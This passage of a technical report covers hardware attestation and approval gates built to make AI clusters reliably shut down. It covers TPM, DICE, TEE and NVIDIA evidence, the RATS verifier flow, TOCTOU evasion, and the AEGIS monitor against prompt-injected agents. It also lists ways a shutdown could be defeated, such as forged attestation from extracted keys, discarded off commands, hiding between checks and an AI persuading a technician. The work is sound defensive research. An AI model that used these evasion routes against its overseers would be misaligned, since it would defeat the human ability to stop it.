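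The log sits in ordinary memory, where an intruder can edit it. To check it, the verifier starts from the initial register values, applies the extend rule to every entry, and compares the results with the registers. If somebody has deleted or altered a measurement, the results won't match. If they do match, the verifier can see from the log, for example, that only the containment policy differs from the approved version. The verifier should rely on the hashes and not the descriptions, because the hashes don't always cover the descriptions.

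The firmware may make further measurements after the operating system has collected the log. Under the Trusted Computing Group's specification, the firmware records these in a second table. A verifier that overlooked this table would calculate the wrong register values and reject a healthy server.

The TPM's signature on the registers is called a quote. The verifier sends a random number, and the TPM signs it together with the registers the verifier asked for, so that an intruder can't pass off an old quote as a new one. The quote covers only those registers. A quote of registers 0 to 7 could be valid on a server with no containment policy, so the verifier has to ask for the register that contains the policy's measurement.

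Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested whether a quote could also identify a model. Using a software imitation of a TPM on a workstation, he extended one register with a digest that stood in for the model. When he changed the digest, the signature remained valid but the checking program reported a register mismatch. He describes this as a feasibility demonstration, and it used neither a real TPM nor a hash of a real model. He used register 3, which on a real server holds the settings of plug-in cards, so an operator copying the idea would need a register from the operating system's range.

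Software can also "seal" a secret, such as a decryption key, so that the TPM itself releases it only when chosen registers hold chosen values. This is a local version of the gate that withholds the key to the weights. The firmware marks the end of its work by extending a separator into registers 0 to 7, and the TPM then can't release a secret sealed to an earlier value of those registers until the next restart. A shutdown design could use this to let the firmware configure a safety timer with a key that the operating system never has access to.

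### DICE

Small controllers often have no TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), another Trusted Computing Group design, needs only a secret inside the chip and a small amount of fixed code. It builds the measurements into the device's keys:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a random secret, U.
2. At reset, fixed code hashes the first layer of changeable firmware, L₁, and calculates s₁ = F(U, H(L₁)). F is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from s₁ to U. The code then blocks all access to U until the next reset.
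3. L₁ receives s₁, hashes the next layer and calculates s₂ = F(s₁, H(L₂)). It erases s₁ before handing over control.
4. Later layers do the same. A layer can also turn its secret into a signing key, and the layer below can certify that key.

If an intruder alters L₁, the chip produces a different s₁, and every later secret changes too. The altered firmware cannot calculate the approved secrets because it has no access to U. An altered machine therefore loses the right key under DICE, whereas with a TPM it keeps the right key and uses it to sign the wrong register values.

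This is useful for a gate because a device with altered firmware cannot decrypt anything encrypted for the approved version. But legitimate updates also change the keys. Updating all 10,000 accelerators in the example cluster could create 10,000 new keys, and the operator would need an automatic way to certify them and re-encrypt any stored secrets.

The H100 uses a similar arrangement, according to Gu and colleagues. Each chip has a permanent identity key. During start-up, the chip uses measurements to derive a second key pair, which signs its attestation reports. The identity key signs a certificate for this second key pair.

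### Protected virtual machines

A TPM's measurements cover the whole host, which may run a lot of software unrelated to the shutdown. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are TEEs that instead protect and measure a single virtual machine. They would suit the approval-checking code, because the verifier would then have far fewer components to approve.

Intel and AMD processors both take a launch measurement of a virtual machine. As the host loads the virtual machine's initial contents, a trusted component hashes them, so the host cannot alter the contents without changing the hash. This component is a protected software module on Intel processors and a separate security processor on AMD processors.

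Launch measurements don't include anything the virtual machine loads later, such as a policy file on a disk. TDX has four extra registers for recording what is loaded after launch, and software inside the virtual machine can extend them by the same rule as a TPM's registers. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so an operator can instead run a virtual TPM in a specially protected part of the virtual machine, or put the expected hash of the disk into the virtual machine's initial contents. Including the hash means the launch measurement covers the disk indirectly, because the virtual machine rejects any block that doesn't match.

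A signed report from either product includes the launch measurement, the security version of the underlying firmware, whether debugging is allowed, and 64 bytes that the software inside can set to any value. Those bytes are important for linking reports from several devices.

TDX and SEV-SNP treat the host as untrusted, so their reports do not cover its hypervisor or network rules. If the host enforces the containment policy, the verifier also needs a TPM quote from the host. If the AI system itself runs in a protected virtual machine, the encryption that prevents the host from reading its memory would presumably also prevent monitors such as DOCA Argus from inspecting it.

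### What NVIDIA's reports cover

An accelerator contains several small processors that run their own firmware. A hash of the server's software doesn't cover this firmware, so the accelerator has to measure it itself and report the results. NVIDIA uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for requesting a device's certificates and signed measurements and for setting up an encrypted connection to it.

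Gu and colleagues pieced together how this works on the H100 from patents, presentations, and experiments with the one open-source part of the system. As the chip starts, each of its internal processors checks the signature on the next one's firmware. The attestation report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component or setting. The verifier downloads reference values from NVIDIA and compares them with the records. If they all match, the user can set the accelerator to accept work.

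The researchers could not settle every detail. For example, NVIDIA's patents and one of its presentations differ on which internal processor produces the report. A follow-up paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), still describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. An outsider can verify that NVIDIA approved an accelerator's firmware, but has limited means of finding out what that firmware does.

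NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything its verification software can report about an accelerator. The list includes:

- the hardware model and a unique identifier;
- the versions of the driver and of the firmware stored on the card;
- whether the measurements match the reference values;
- whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging is enabled;
- whether the random number in the report matches the one in the request;
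- optionally, the accelerator's physical links to NVSwitches, the chips that connect accelerators to each other.

The list has no entry for the model's weights, the programs the accelerator is running, the containment policy or a watchdog. NVIDIA designed these reports to reassure customers who send private data to a rented accelerator, and those customers don't need to know whether anyone can shut it down. According to the page, the architecture check accepts only the Ampere and Hopper generations, so operators of newer accelerators should confirm which entries apply to theirs.

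The "driver" measurement is easy to misread. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the check still passed after they loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel driver. A reply explained that the accelerator measures the firmware stored on the card, the card's fuses, and the firmware that the driver loads onto the card. It does not measure the driver itself, which runs on the CPU.

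This gap is serious for a shutdown because the driver sends work to the accelerator, and a modified driver could ignore an instruction to stop. The user concluded that the processor's own attestation would have to cover the driver, using a tool such as IMA or dm-verity. On the example server, the launch program could measure the driver into a TPM or TDX register before loading it.

NVIDIA has also extended attestation to its networking products. Version 5.0 of NVIDIA's guide to device attestation lists the ConnectX-7, 8 and 9 network cards, BlueField-3, and the chip in its sixth-generation NVLink switch, which connects accelerators. It doesn't list BlueField-4, the processor that runs Sentry, so a buyer who relies on Sentry should ask NVIDIA how to verify it. BlueField processors run their own operating systems. Editing Sentry's rules might not change the firmware's hash, so software on the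 BlueField would have to measure the rules separately.

The server's TPM may lack these measurements or hold outdated ones. The Trusted Computing Group says that firmware "should" measure devices that support SPDM, and that it may make this mandatory in a future version. It also warns that some devices can receive new firmware while the server is running, which leaves the TPM's values out of date until the next restart. The verifier can avoid both problems by requesting a report directly from each device.

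### What a shutdown claim requires

An operator who claims that a server can be shut down needs evidence about everything that could defeat the shutdown. The table gives a minimum list. The watchdog in the fourth row is a hardware timer that resets the machine unless it receives a validly signed postponement.

| State to measure | How it could defeat the shutdown | Who measures it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
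| Firmware versions | An old version may have a flaw that bypasses later controls | The first code on each device, and the server's firmware for the main board | At every reset |
| Debug state | A debug connection may let someone change code after the check | The security hardware in each processor and device | At reset, and again for each report |
| Access policy | A looser policy gives the system routes that the stop doesn't close | The launch program, or the BlueField's software if it enforces the policy | Before the policy takes effect, and at every change |
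| Watchdog settings | A disabled timer or a very long time limit leaves the machine running | The controller that contains the timer | Before the timer starts, and at every change |
| Approval-checking code | Altered code could accept a forged or expired approval | The processor, as part of the TEE's launch measurement | When the TEE starts |
| Identity of the weights | The server could run a model that nobody approved | The launch program | Before the weights reach the accelerators |
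| Interconnect settings | Accelerators outside the stopped group could continue the job | The accelerators and the switches between them | When the operator groups the accelerators, and after any rewiring |
| Network-card settings | A second route could bypass the monitored one | The card's firmware, and the software that loads its rules | At the card's reset, and at every change |

Existing products supply much of the evidence for firmware versions and debug state, and TDX or SEV-SNP can measure the approval-checking code. The operator will probably have to write or commission code to measure the access policy, the watchdog and the weights. Sokolov notes that not all deployments today include a measurement of the model in the attested state.

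The watchdog measurement should include whether the timer is on, its time limit, and the public key it uses to check postponements. It should leave out the countdown, which changes constantly and would never match a reference value.

Model weights are slow to measure because the files are so large. If a model occupies one terabyte and a server can hash five gigabytes a second, a full measurement takes 200 seconds at each start. A hash tree shortens the wait. The launch program divides the file into blocks, hashes each block separately and then hashes the list of results. This lets it process many blocks at once and check each one as it loads. The operator must also measure any small add-on files that adjust the weights, since these can change a model's behaviour considerably.

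NVIDIA's configuration template names a source of evidence for each layer. For the server platform, the source is a validation report from the manufacturer or integrator, which shows that somebody tested that type of server. The report does not measure the current state of a particular machine, so a verifier should record it separately from signed measurements.

### Linking the evidence from several devices

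The example server has at least ten sources of evidence: its processor, eight accelerators and a network card. Each could send a genuine report even though the reports together gave a false description of the server. An intruder who controlled a server with one altered accelerator could forward the verifier's request to an unaltered accelerator elsewhere in the building and return that accelerator's report. Sending all ten devices the same random number would not prevent this, because the intruder could forward the number too.

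The 64 spare bytes in a TDX or SEV-SNP report provide part of the solution. Attested software inside the protected virtual machine collects the other reports and calculates:

d = H(n ‖ G₁ ‖ … ‖ G₈ ‖ N)

Here n is the verifier's random number, G₁ to G₈ are hashes of the accelerators' reports, and N is a hash of the network card's report. The software puts d into the spare bytes, and the processor signs it along with the virtual machine's measurements. The verifier recalculates d from the reports it received, so nobody can swap in a different accelerator's report without invalidating the processor's signature. Sokolov used the same technique to tie a record of an agent's action to a TPM quote, and his checking program rejected a forged record.

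This establishes which reports belong together, but the software could still have collected one of them from the wrong accelerator. An encrypted connection can prevent this. Alibaba Cloud describes how the driver inside the processor's TEE agrees on keys with the accelerator over SPDM, after which only encrypted data crosses the link between them. If the driver checks that the accelerator it shares keys with also signed the report, an intruder can't attest one accelerator and send the work to another.

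Attesting a server with eight accelerators is harder than attesting a server with one. When Gu and colleagues studied the H100 in 2025, its confidential mode did not support several accelerators working together. Google Cloud's programming interface now has separate formats for one accelerator and for several, and can also carry reports from NVSwitches. The verifier also needs the expected number of reports, because eight good reports do not rule out a ninth accelerator that it did not query. The operator therefore needs an independent list of the hardware in each server.

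The encrypted connection also does not establish where an accelerator is. In Intel's description of combined attestation for TDX and NVIDIA accelerators, the accelerator can be "local or remote". Its location makes little difference to a customer protecting data, but it could matter a great deal for a shutdown, because cutting a server's power will not stop an accelerator powered from elsewhere.

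The TPM and the network card need a different kind of link because they don't normally share such an encrypted connection with the protected virtual machine. When installing a server, the operator can record the identities of its processor, TPM, accelerators and network card, and the verifier can reject any unrecorded combination. The switch at the other end of the network card's cable can also block traffic until the card proves that it holds the key from its attestation certificate, which ties the report to a particular cable.

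Repairs make this record hard to maintain. If technicians replaced one per cent of the accelerators each month, they would have to update it 100 times, and each missed update could take a healthy server out of service. A false entry would be worse, because it could make an unapproved accelerator look like part of an approved server. The record should therefore be kept with the verifier, where the servers' administrator accounts cannot access it, and a second person should approve each change.

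## Checking the evidence and its limits

Each of the 1,250 servers can now send the verifier signed reports, certificates and event logs, which the verifier has to turn into a yes or no that a gate can act on. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has published a general architecture for this called Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS). *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out which parties take part and what they send each other, and leaves exact formats and protocols to other documents.

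The attester is the device that produces evidence, here a server. The relying party acts on the verifier's answer, so the relying party is the gate in a shutdown design.

### From request to signed result

Suppose a server has just restarted and needs the key to the model's weights. A separate key server acts as the gate. The check could go like this:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
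2. The server's devices sign their measurements together with the nonce. The server returns the signed reports with the certificates and the event log.
3. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and that the reply arrived within a time limit.
4. It follows the signature chain. A certificate must vouch for the key that signed each report, another certificate must vouch for that one, and so on up to a manufacturer's key that the verifier already stores.
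5. It looks up whether anyone has revoked a certificate in the chain, for example because a key leaked.
6. It replays the event log and confirms that the results match the signed registers.
7. It compares each measurement with the reference values and applies any further rules, such as "debugging must be off".
8. It signs a result with an expiry time. The key server checks the verifier's signature, applies its own rules and releases the key.

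Log replay applies only to devices with TPM-style registers, and RFC 9334 does not cover it. It makes sense to replay the log after checking signatures, because event logs are long and complicated, and someone could write one to exploit a bug in the verifier. Checking signatures first keeps out logs from senders without a genuine key, although a compromised server that has one could still send a malicious log.

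The gate could do all of this itself, but it would then have to process evidence from Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and the makers of the TPMs. With a separate verifier, the gate needs to store only one key and read one simple format. However, an intruder who controls the verifier controls every gate that relies on it, and could get altered software approved by adding one false reference value. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the relying party, here the gate, can first have the verifier attest to its own condition.

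RATS allows two ways for the verifier's result to reach a gate. In the "passport" model, the server gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to each gate. In the "background-check" model, the server gives its evidence to the gate, which forwards it to the verifier. Passports keep working through a short verifier outage, but a server can also keep using its passport after an intruder has taken over the server. Background checks give a more recent result, but the verifier has to be available whenever a gate needs one. In both models, the gate assumes by default that a server is not compliant. This default fails closed, so an unreachable verifier eventually causes false stops.

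A valid signature chain shows that a device is genuine, but not that it belongs in the cluster. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The 50 stolen servers in the earlier example would still have genuine keys, so the verifier also has to check each device against the operator's own record.

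### How recent is the evidence?

A device can show that its evidence is recent by adding a signed timestamp, but this requires a clock that the verifier trusts, and many TEEs have to rely on a clock outside the protected area. Nonces avoid the need for a trusted clock. In a third method, epoch IDs, a central service broadcasts a new number at intervals and every device includes the latest number in its evidence, so the verifier doesn't have to store a nonce for each request. However, an attacker who delays the broadcasts can get old evidence accepted as current, and one who blocks them can make healthy servers look out of date. Storing 1,250 nonces is easy, so a cluster of this size has little reason to take those risks.

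A correct nonce proves only that the signature is recent. If a server last restarted 40 days ago, its TPM will put a fresh signature on measurements that are 40 days old.

### Reference values, updates and public logs

Reference values typically come from manufacturers. NVIDIA would supply them for the accelerator firmware, the server's maker would supply them for the main board's firmware, and the operating system's supplier would supply them for the kernel. The operator would have to produce its own for the containment policy, the launch program and the approval-checking code. A common file format would make it easier to combine values from these sources. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a 2026 draft of such a format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest.

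A verifier that replays the event log needs fewer reference values. Suppose one register covers the launch program, the containment policy and the model-serving software, and the operator currently approves two, three and four versions of them. If the verifier compared only the final register value, it would need 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 reference values. With the log, it needs nine, one for each version. It can also forbid particular combinations, such as new serving software with an old policy.

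Updates are a likely source of false stops. The operator should add the new reference value before the first server installs an update, and remove the old value only after the last server has installed it. If technicians update 50 servers an hour, the whole cluster takes 25 hours, and the verifier accepts both versions throughout. An intruder could use that time to put a vulnerable old version back on an updated server. To prevent this, the verifier can record which servers have moved to the new version and refuse the old one from them. A wrong reference value would make every updated server fail the check, so the operator should try the new value on a few servers first.

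The verifier also has to trust whoever supplies the values. A supplier under pressure, or an intruder with the supplier's signing key, could approve a malicious build for a single customer. Public logs of approved builds make this harder to hide. The supplier adds the hash of every build to a log that anyone can read and nobody can edit without detection, and the verifier rejects builds that are missing from the log. The log is usually a hash tree, so proving that a build is among a million entries takes about 20 hashes. Web browsers use similar logs to detect improperly issued website certificates.

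A log entry doesn't show that a build is safe, and somebody has to watch the log for suspicious entries. An entry is more informative if inspectors can read the source code and the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. Inspectors can then match the hash to code they have read. This would be most useful to an authority that distrusts an operator, because the operator writes much of the software that matters for a shutdown.

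This is in tension with Birkholz and colleagues' advice to consider keeping reference values and checking policies confidential, since both can show an attacker what defences are in place. One compromise is to publish the hash of a containment policy and show its text only to inspectors.

### What a passed check supports

People may take a passed check to mean that an AI system is safe. It helps to separate three claims, which need different evidence:

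| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded the approved software | Measured boot and a passed check | The approved software has an undiscovered flaw |
| The software is still intact | Measurements during operation, or hardware that records changes | An intruder changes something that nobody measures |
| The AI system is behaving acceptably | Monitoring of its actions against rules | It does harm through actions the rules allow |

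Ordinary attestation supports only the claim about loading.

### Changes after the measurement

An intruder who exploits a flaw in a running kernel can alter it in memory without loading a new file or restarting the server, so the registers keep their approved values and the server passes its next check. The intruder can also replace a program, use the altered version and restore the original before the next measurement. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

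*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) analyses this problem for microcontrollers, the small computers in devices such as sensors. In its example, a group of sensors measures energy use in a city. An attacker installs software that reports false readings, then restores the approved software just before the daily check. Surprise checks don't help, because the attacker's software can delete itself when it detects an incoming request.

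The desired security is defined as a game between a verifier and an attacker. The verifier picks a start time, after which the attacker controls all of the device's software. Later, the verifier sends a challenge. The attacker wins if the device passes even though its program memory differed from the approved version at any moment since the start time. A scheme is secure if the attacker's chance of winning is negligible.

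Measuring more often is the obvious remedy, but De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon show that it is too expensive. The share of processor time left for useful work is

U = C_app / (C_app + C_RA)

where C_app is the number of processor cycles between checks and C_RA is the number each check takes. To catch every intrusion, C_app has to be smaller than the number of cycles the fastest intrusion needs. They assume one million cycles for that, and checking 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million. U is then below 1 / 4.6, or about 22 per cent, so the device would spend almost four-fifths of its time checking itself. Some intrusions would be much faster than a million cycles, which would make the figure worse.

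Their remedy, RATA, adds a small circuit that detects writes to program memory and records the time of the latest one. Software can read this record but not change it, and any attempt by software to write there resets the device. The attestation covers the record, so the verifier can compare the time of the last change with that of the last authorised update. An intruder can't hide a change by restoring the old program, because restoring it is also a write and updates the recorded time.

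Cheap microcontrollers often lack a reliable clock, so a second version stores the verifier's challenge instead of the time. After any change to program memory, the circuit saves the next authenticated challenge. If the saved challenge is newer than the verifier expected, the program has changed since the last good check. The device must authenticate the verifier's requests, or an intruder could send it an old challenge and restore the expected value.

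The researchers built both versions into an open-source copy of a commercial microcontroller and used software to check mathematically that the circuits followed their specifications. The version with a clock added 1.4 per cent to the chip's logic and registers, while the clockless version added 3.8 per cent to the logic and 4.8 per cent to the registers. Once the verifier knows the program's contents, it can check the 32-byte record of changes instead of the whole program. For a 4-kilobyte program, this was about ten times faster.

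RATA's proofs depend on the device being simple. Its processor can run code only from program memory, which rarely changes, and the analysis excludes changes to data and invasive attacks on the hardware. A server constantly loads code into ordinary memory, and its accelerators and network cards may write to that memory directly. A circuit that recorded the time of the latest write would show that it happened a moment ago, which would be useless to the verifier. A language model's instructions are also data, so text can hijack an agent without changing any program.

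The idea of a change record that software cannot erase does carry over, and TPMs already keep such records. Software cannot undo an extension to a boot register, so if the kernel measures each program before running it, evidence of an altered program remains until the next restart. A TPM quote also contains a signed count of resets. If an intruder restarted a server with altered software and then restarted it with the approved software, the registers would look correct but the count would be too high. Neither record reveals changes made directly in the memory of a running kernel.

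A designer could also reserve stronger protection for the few components that a shutdown depends on. The approval-checking code and the containment policy are small and rarely change, so a hypervisor could block writes to the memory that holds them. The controller that runs the watchdog timer may closely resemble the microcontrollers in the study, so RATA could perhaps protect it with few changes.

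An intruder in a cluster could leave each server just before its check and return afterwards. Every server would pass, although the intruder was always present somewhere in the cluster. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon address this by looking for a period when every device was in a good state. Suppose the verifier challenges server A at 10:00 and server B at 10:20. A has not changed since 9:00, and B has not changed since 9:40. If both pass, both were in a good state from 9:40 to 10:00. In general, the common period runs from the latest change on any device to the earliest challenge. If the latest change comes after the earliest challenge, the checks do not rule out an intruder who moves between servers.

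### Attesting an agent's actions

An intact server can still run an agent that someone has tricked into stealing data. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose checking the agent's actions instead. Their system, AEGIS, is for shared scientific computing clusters, where an agent may read hidden instructions in a data file and then misuse its legitimate passwords and permissions. They use "attestation" to mean signed reports of behaviour from monitoring software, and they do not use a TPM or a TEE.

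AEGIS gives each agent a profile that lists the files, network destinations and tools its task requires and sets a limit on outgoing data. A monitor in each machine's Linux kernel watches six types of request that programs make, such as opening a file or connecting to a network. Every second, a program on the machine signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent reading a file that another has just written. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, withdraw its access to files, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

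Li and colleagues tested the working system on one server with 256 processor cores. They ran four attacks three times each:

- instructions hidden in a shared data file;
- instructions left in temporary storage by another user's job;
- a compromised tool;
- two agents working together to smuggle data out.

AEGIS detected all four attacks in every trial. The median delay was about half a second, and the verifier used less than 0.055 per cent of processor time. The delay mostly reflects the test's design, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, the delay rose to five seconds. These delays cover only detection and don't include the time taken to end the job.

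The attacks had sent out a median of between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. This is a tiny part of a scientific data set or a model's weights, but even 50 bytes is enough to hold a 32-byte cryptographic key. AEGIS would be better at limiting a large theft than at protecting a secret that a single leak compromises.

The researchers also replayed four recorded attacks in a simulator. AEGIS detected all four, while three simpler defences (network monitoring, file auditing and strict sandboxing) detected two each, and a system that analysed each agent separately detected none. Removing any one of four specialised checks made AEGIS miss one attack. One of these checks, which looks for known malicious instructions, is off by default, so the default configuration would have missed the compromised tool in the simulator. A version that checked only file paths missed all four attacks.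 The sample is small and the designers chose the attacks themselves. An attacker who knew the profile could also try to stay within it.

The study tested for false stops with 42 legitimate actions in six workflows, and none raised an alarm. If those actions were independent and typical, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An operator whose cluster runs agents that take thousands of actions an hour would need far more testing before letting such alarms end jobs automatically.

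AEGIS also depends on a trustworthy kernel, monitor and job scheduler. Li and colleagues say it does not solve the problem of an attacker with full privileges on the machine, and the agents in the July incident gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hardware attestation could help by showing that each server had loaded the approved kernel and monitor, but the servers would still need the protections against later changes.

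Sokolov considers the related problem of whether to believe an agent's records afterwards. Software can sign a consistent log of an agent's actions even if somebody has secretly replaced the model or disabled a safety filter. He proposes tying each record to RATS evidence about the machine and giving two verdicts. The first is whether a valid person or policy authorised the action. The second is whether the machine's evidence matched the reference values, conflicted with them, or was out of date. The combination to look for is an action that appears authorised on a machine whose evidence conflicts with the approved state.

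In his experiment with an emulated TPM, the action record was also made up, and the simplified verifier did not check the manufacturer's certificate chain. The verifier did class an old quote as out of date when he replayed it with a new nonce. He varied only the machine's state, so the authorisation verdict was the same throughout. He points out that a language model's output is often partly random, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce it by running the model again. The record ties an output to a machine state, but it does not prove that the approved model would have produced that output. After a shutdown, the record could help to establish what happened, but it does not stop anything.

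### Physical attacks on TEEs

The procedure assumes that nobody can extract a device's signing key. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that broke this assumption for TEEs in server processors. All three require physical access, because the attacker must attach hardware to the connection between the processor and its memory. Intel acknowledged that Battering RAM and WireTap could expose attestation keys.

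According to SecurityWeek, those two attacks worked only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 and so affects Intel TDX and the latest version of AMD SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted keys from fully updated machines. They could also use the keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection, which relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, and run AI workloads without that protection.

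After the attacks, the contents of protected memory were no longer guaranteed to be secret, and signed evidence no longer proved which software a machine was running. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes how the TEE.fail team forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements that passed at the highest trust level. Anyone with the stolen signing key can sign any measurements, including the approved ones, with the current nonce. The signature chain is valid, so the check passes unless someone has learned of the theft and revoked the certificate.

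Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its products are not meant to withstand such physical attacks. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, and the forum post adds that Intel cannot repair its memory encryption with a processor update. The weakness will probably last as long as the affected processors do.

How much these attacks affect a shutdown depends on who has physical access to the machine. An AI system that has taken over a server's software cannot attach anything to its memory. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* notes that TEEs aim to protect against attackers with full control of a machine's software, and these attacks do not show that such an attacker could extract the keys. Attestation therefore keeps most of its value for an operator stopping its own system. Still, a system might persuade a technician to help, or obtain a key that someone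 had extracted from a machine elsewhere. A verifier that accepted any genuine Intel or AMD key would accept the extracted key, but one that accepted only the keys in the operator's record would reject it. Birkholz and colleagues recommend narrowing trust in this way because physical possession allows so many attacks.

An outside authority facing an unwilling operator is much worse off. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEEs separate the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it and from whoever controls the data. The authority relies on this separation, which an operator with $1,000 of equipment may now be able to undo. A list of approved devices doesn't help, because the operator owns the devices on the list. TPM quotes might provide some independent evidence, since a separate TPM keeps its key out of the server's main memory, but an operator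 can also attack the TPM's connections to the circuit board.

The authority therefore needs physical control as well as signatures. According to the forum post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, and an operator could remove the equipment once it had the key. Occasional inspections might find nothing, so tamper-evident seals and continuous camera coverage would be more useful. Tamper-resistant enclosures around the accelerators could also help, but they would have to cover the CPU and its memory to stop these attacks. Without such measures, remote evidence from an operator's own building is a weak reason to believe that a shutdown mechanism is in place.

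Thieves with the 50 stolen servers have unlimited time to extract keys, but the keys are useful only if the thieves want something that requires passing a check. For example, they might forge evidence to obtain the key to the model's weights. Once the operator discovers the theft, it can revoke the servers' certificates and remove the servers from its record. The verifier will then refuse their evidence, even if the measurements look convincing. Until then, the stolen servers could pass as part of the cluster, so the operator should also restrict which network connections can reach the key server and investigate as soon as a server goes missing.

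## Making continued operation depend on approval

An operator can use the verifier's result to stop a server in two ways. With an off command, the server runs until it receives a message to stop. With a time-limited approval, the server holds a signed permission that expires after a few minutes or hours, and it stops unless an approval service renews the permission. The service signs a renewal only if the server has passed the verifier's check and nobody has ordered a stop.

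### Commands and expiring approvals

When everything works, an off command stops a chip faster than withholding approval does, but someone can block the command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes licences for AI chips and calls refusing to renew a licence the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) adds that no reliable way exists to send an off signal to shielded, offline chips in unknown places.

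An intruder who has taken over a server can block messages much as an owner can. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021), a design for microcontrollers, starts from the premise that malware can discard commands meant for a device's root of trust.

| Situation | Off command | Expiring approval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | The server stops within seconds | The server stops when its current approval expires |
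| The network is cut | The server keeps running | The server stops at expiry |
| An intruder controls the host | The intruder can discard the command | The server stops at expiry, if the intruder can't control the timer or forge an approval |
| The approval service fails | Servers keep running | Healthy servers stop too |

An operator can use both. The command stops most servers quickly, and expiry stops any that ignored it.

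Expiry should normally pause a machine rather than disable it permanently, because any realistic check sometimes rejects a legitimate chip. *5G CATS* (2026), a design against chip smuggling, changed an earlier system called PowerCATS for this reason. PowerCATS overwrote a chip's key after a failed check, so the chip could never start again, and the system would eventually have disabled legitimate chips. 5G CATS instead issues a signed lease after each passed check, halts computation when the lease expires, and lets it resume after the next pass.

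With leases alone, a cheater who fails only some checks could keep computing between failures. *5G CATS* therefore flags a chip that fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. If a compliant chip fails one check in 1,000 on average, and failures are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging it in any given window of 1,000 checks is about one in a million. An approval service could count failures the same way to find servers that need human inspection.

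### Withholding the key to the weights

The first of three possible gates is the key that decrypts the model's weights. The key server encrypts this key so that only the attested software on an approved machine can read it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard, recommends that an accelerator used to hold weights prove its identity and configuration before it receives any sensitive data.

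Because withholding the key does not stop a model that is already in memory, the operator also has to reset the server or cut its power. A reset can leave data in memory, so trusted start-up code should erase the server's memory, including the accelerators', before anything else runs.

The approval gate also fails if someone has saved the key or a decrypted copy of the weights, because the server can then reload the model without approval. Keeping the key inside a TEE makes it harder to copy, and restricting which files the system can write helps prevent it from saving decrypted weights. If the key leaks, re-encrypting the weights with a new key doesn't protect existing copies encrypted with the old one.

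An operator may want to know whether a server has restarted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests giving the machine a password at start-up, which its software keeps only in memory. If the server can still return the password, it has not lost power since then. Failure to return it doesn't prove a restart, because the software may still have the password.

### Admitting machines to the network

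The second gate is the network connection. Switches carry a server's traffic only while the server has a valid approval, so they can cut off a running system without a restart. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends that accelerators authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the host. An unapproved machine then can't join a job that runs across several servers.

The effect of disconnecting servers depends on how the model runs. If a model is split across 20 servers, disconnecting them halts it because they can't exchange intermediate results. In the example cluster, each server holds a complete copy, so a disconnected server can keep computing on data it already has, but it can't receive new requests or send anything out.

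The switch must remove a server's permission when the approval expires. If it checks the server only when the server first connects, a connection opened at 9:00 might still be working at midnight. *AI-Paging* (2026) describes a prototype that enforces expiry, although it does not use attestation. The prototype directs users' traffic to AI services under the rule "no lease, no steering". When a lease expires or the controller revokes it, the controller removes the matching network rules. The prototype's logs let a tester check whether any rule outlived its lease.

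The prototype also moves users between services without interruption by setting up the new path before removing the old one, so both exist for a limited time. A shutdown design must either include that overlap in its stopping time or forbid such moves once someone has ordered a stop.

### An authenticated watchdog timer

The third gate is an authenticated watchdog timer, which resets the machine unless it keeps receiving validly signed messages that postpone the reset. Many computers already have an ordinary watchdog timer to restart them after a crash, but it accepts unsigned messages, so an intruder can postpone the reset.

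*Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the timer as part of Cider, a system for recovering thousands of hacked sensors and controllers without sending a technician to each one. Cider was designed to give a central server, the hub, "dominance" over each device, meaning the hub can choose any code and force the device to run it within a bounded time. In a shutdown design, the hub would serve as both the verifier and the approval service.

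The protocol depends on latches, which are hardware locks that software can close but only a reset can open. It works like this:

1. After a reset, Cider's start-up code runs first. It derives the device's DICE keys and latches the secret behind them, so later software can't read it.
2. The code checks that the hub has authorised the main software. If not, it gets an authorised version from the hub and installs it.
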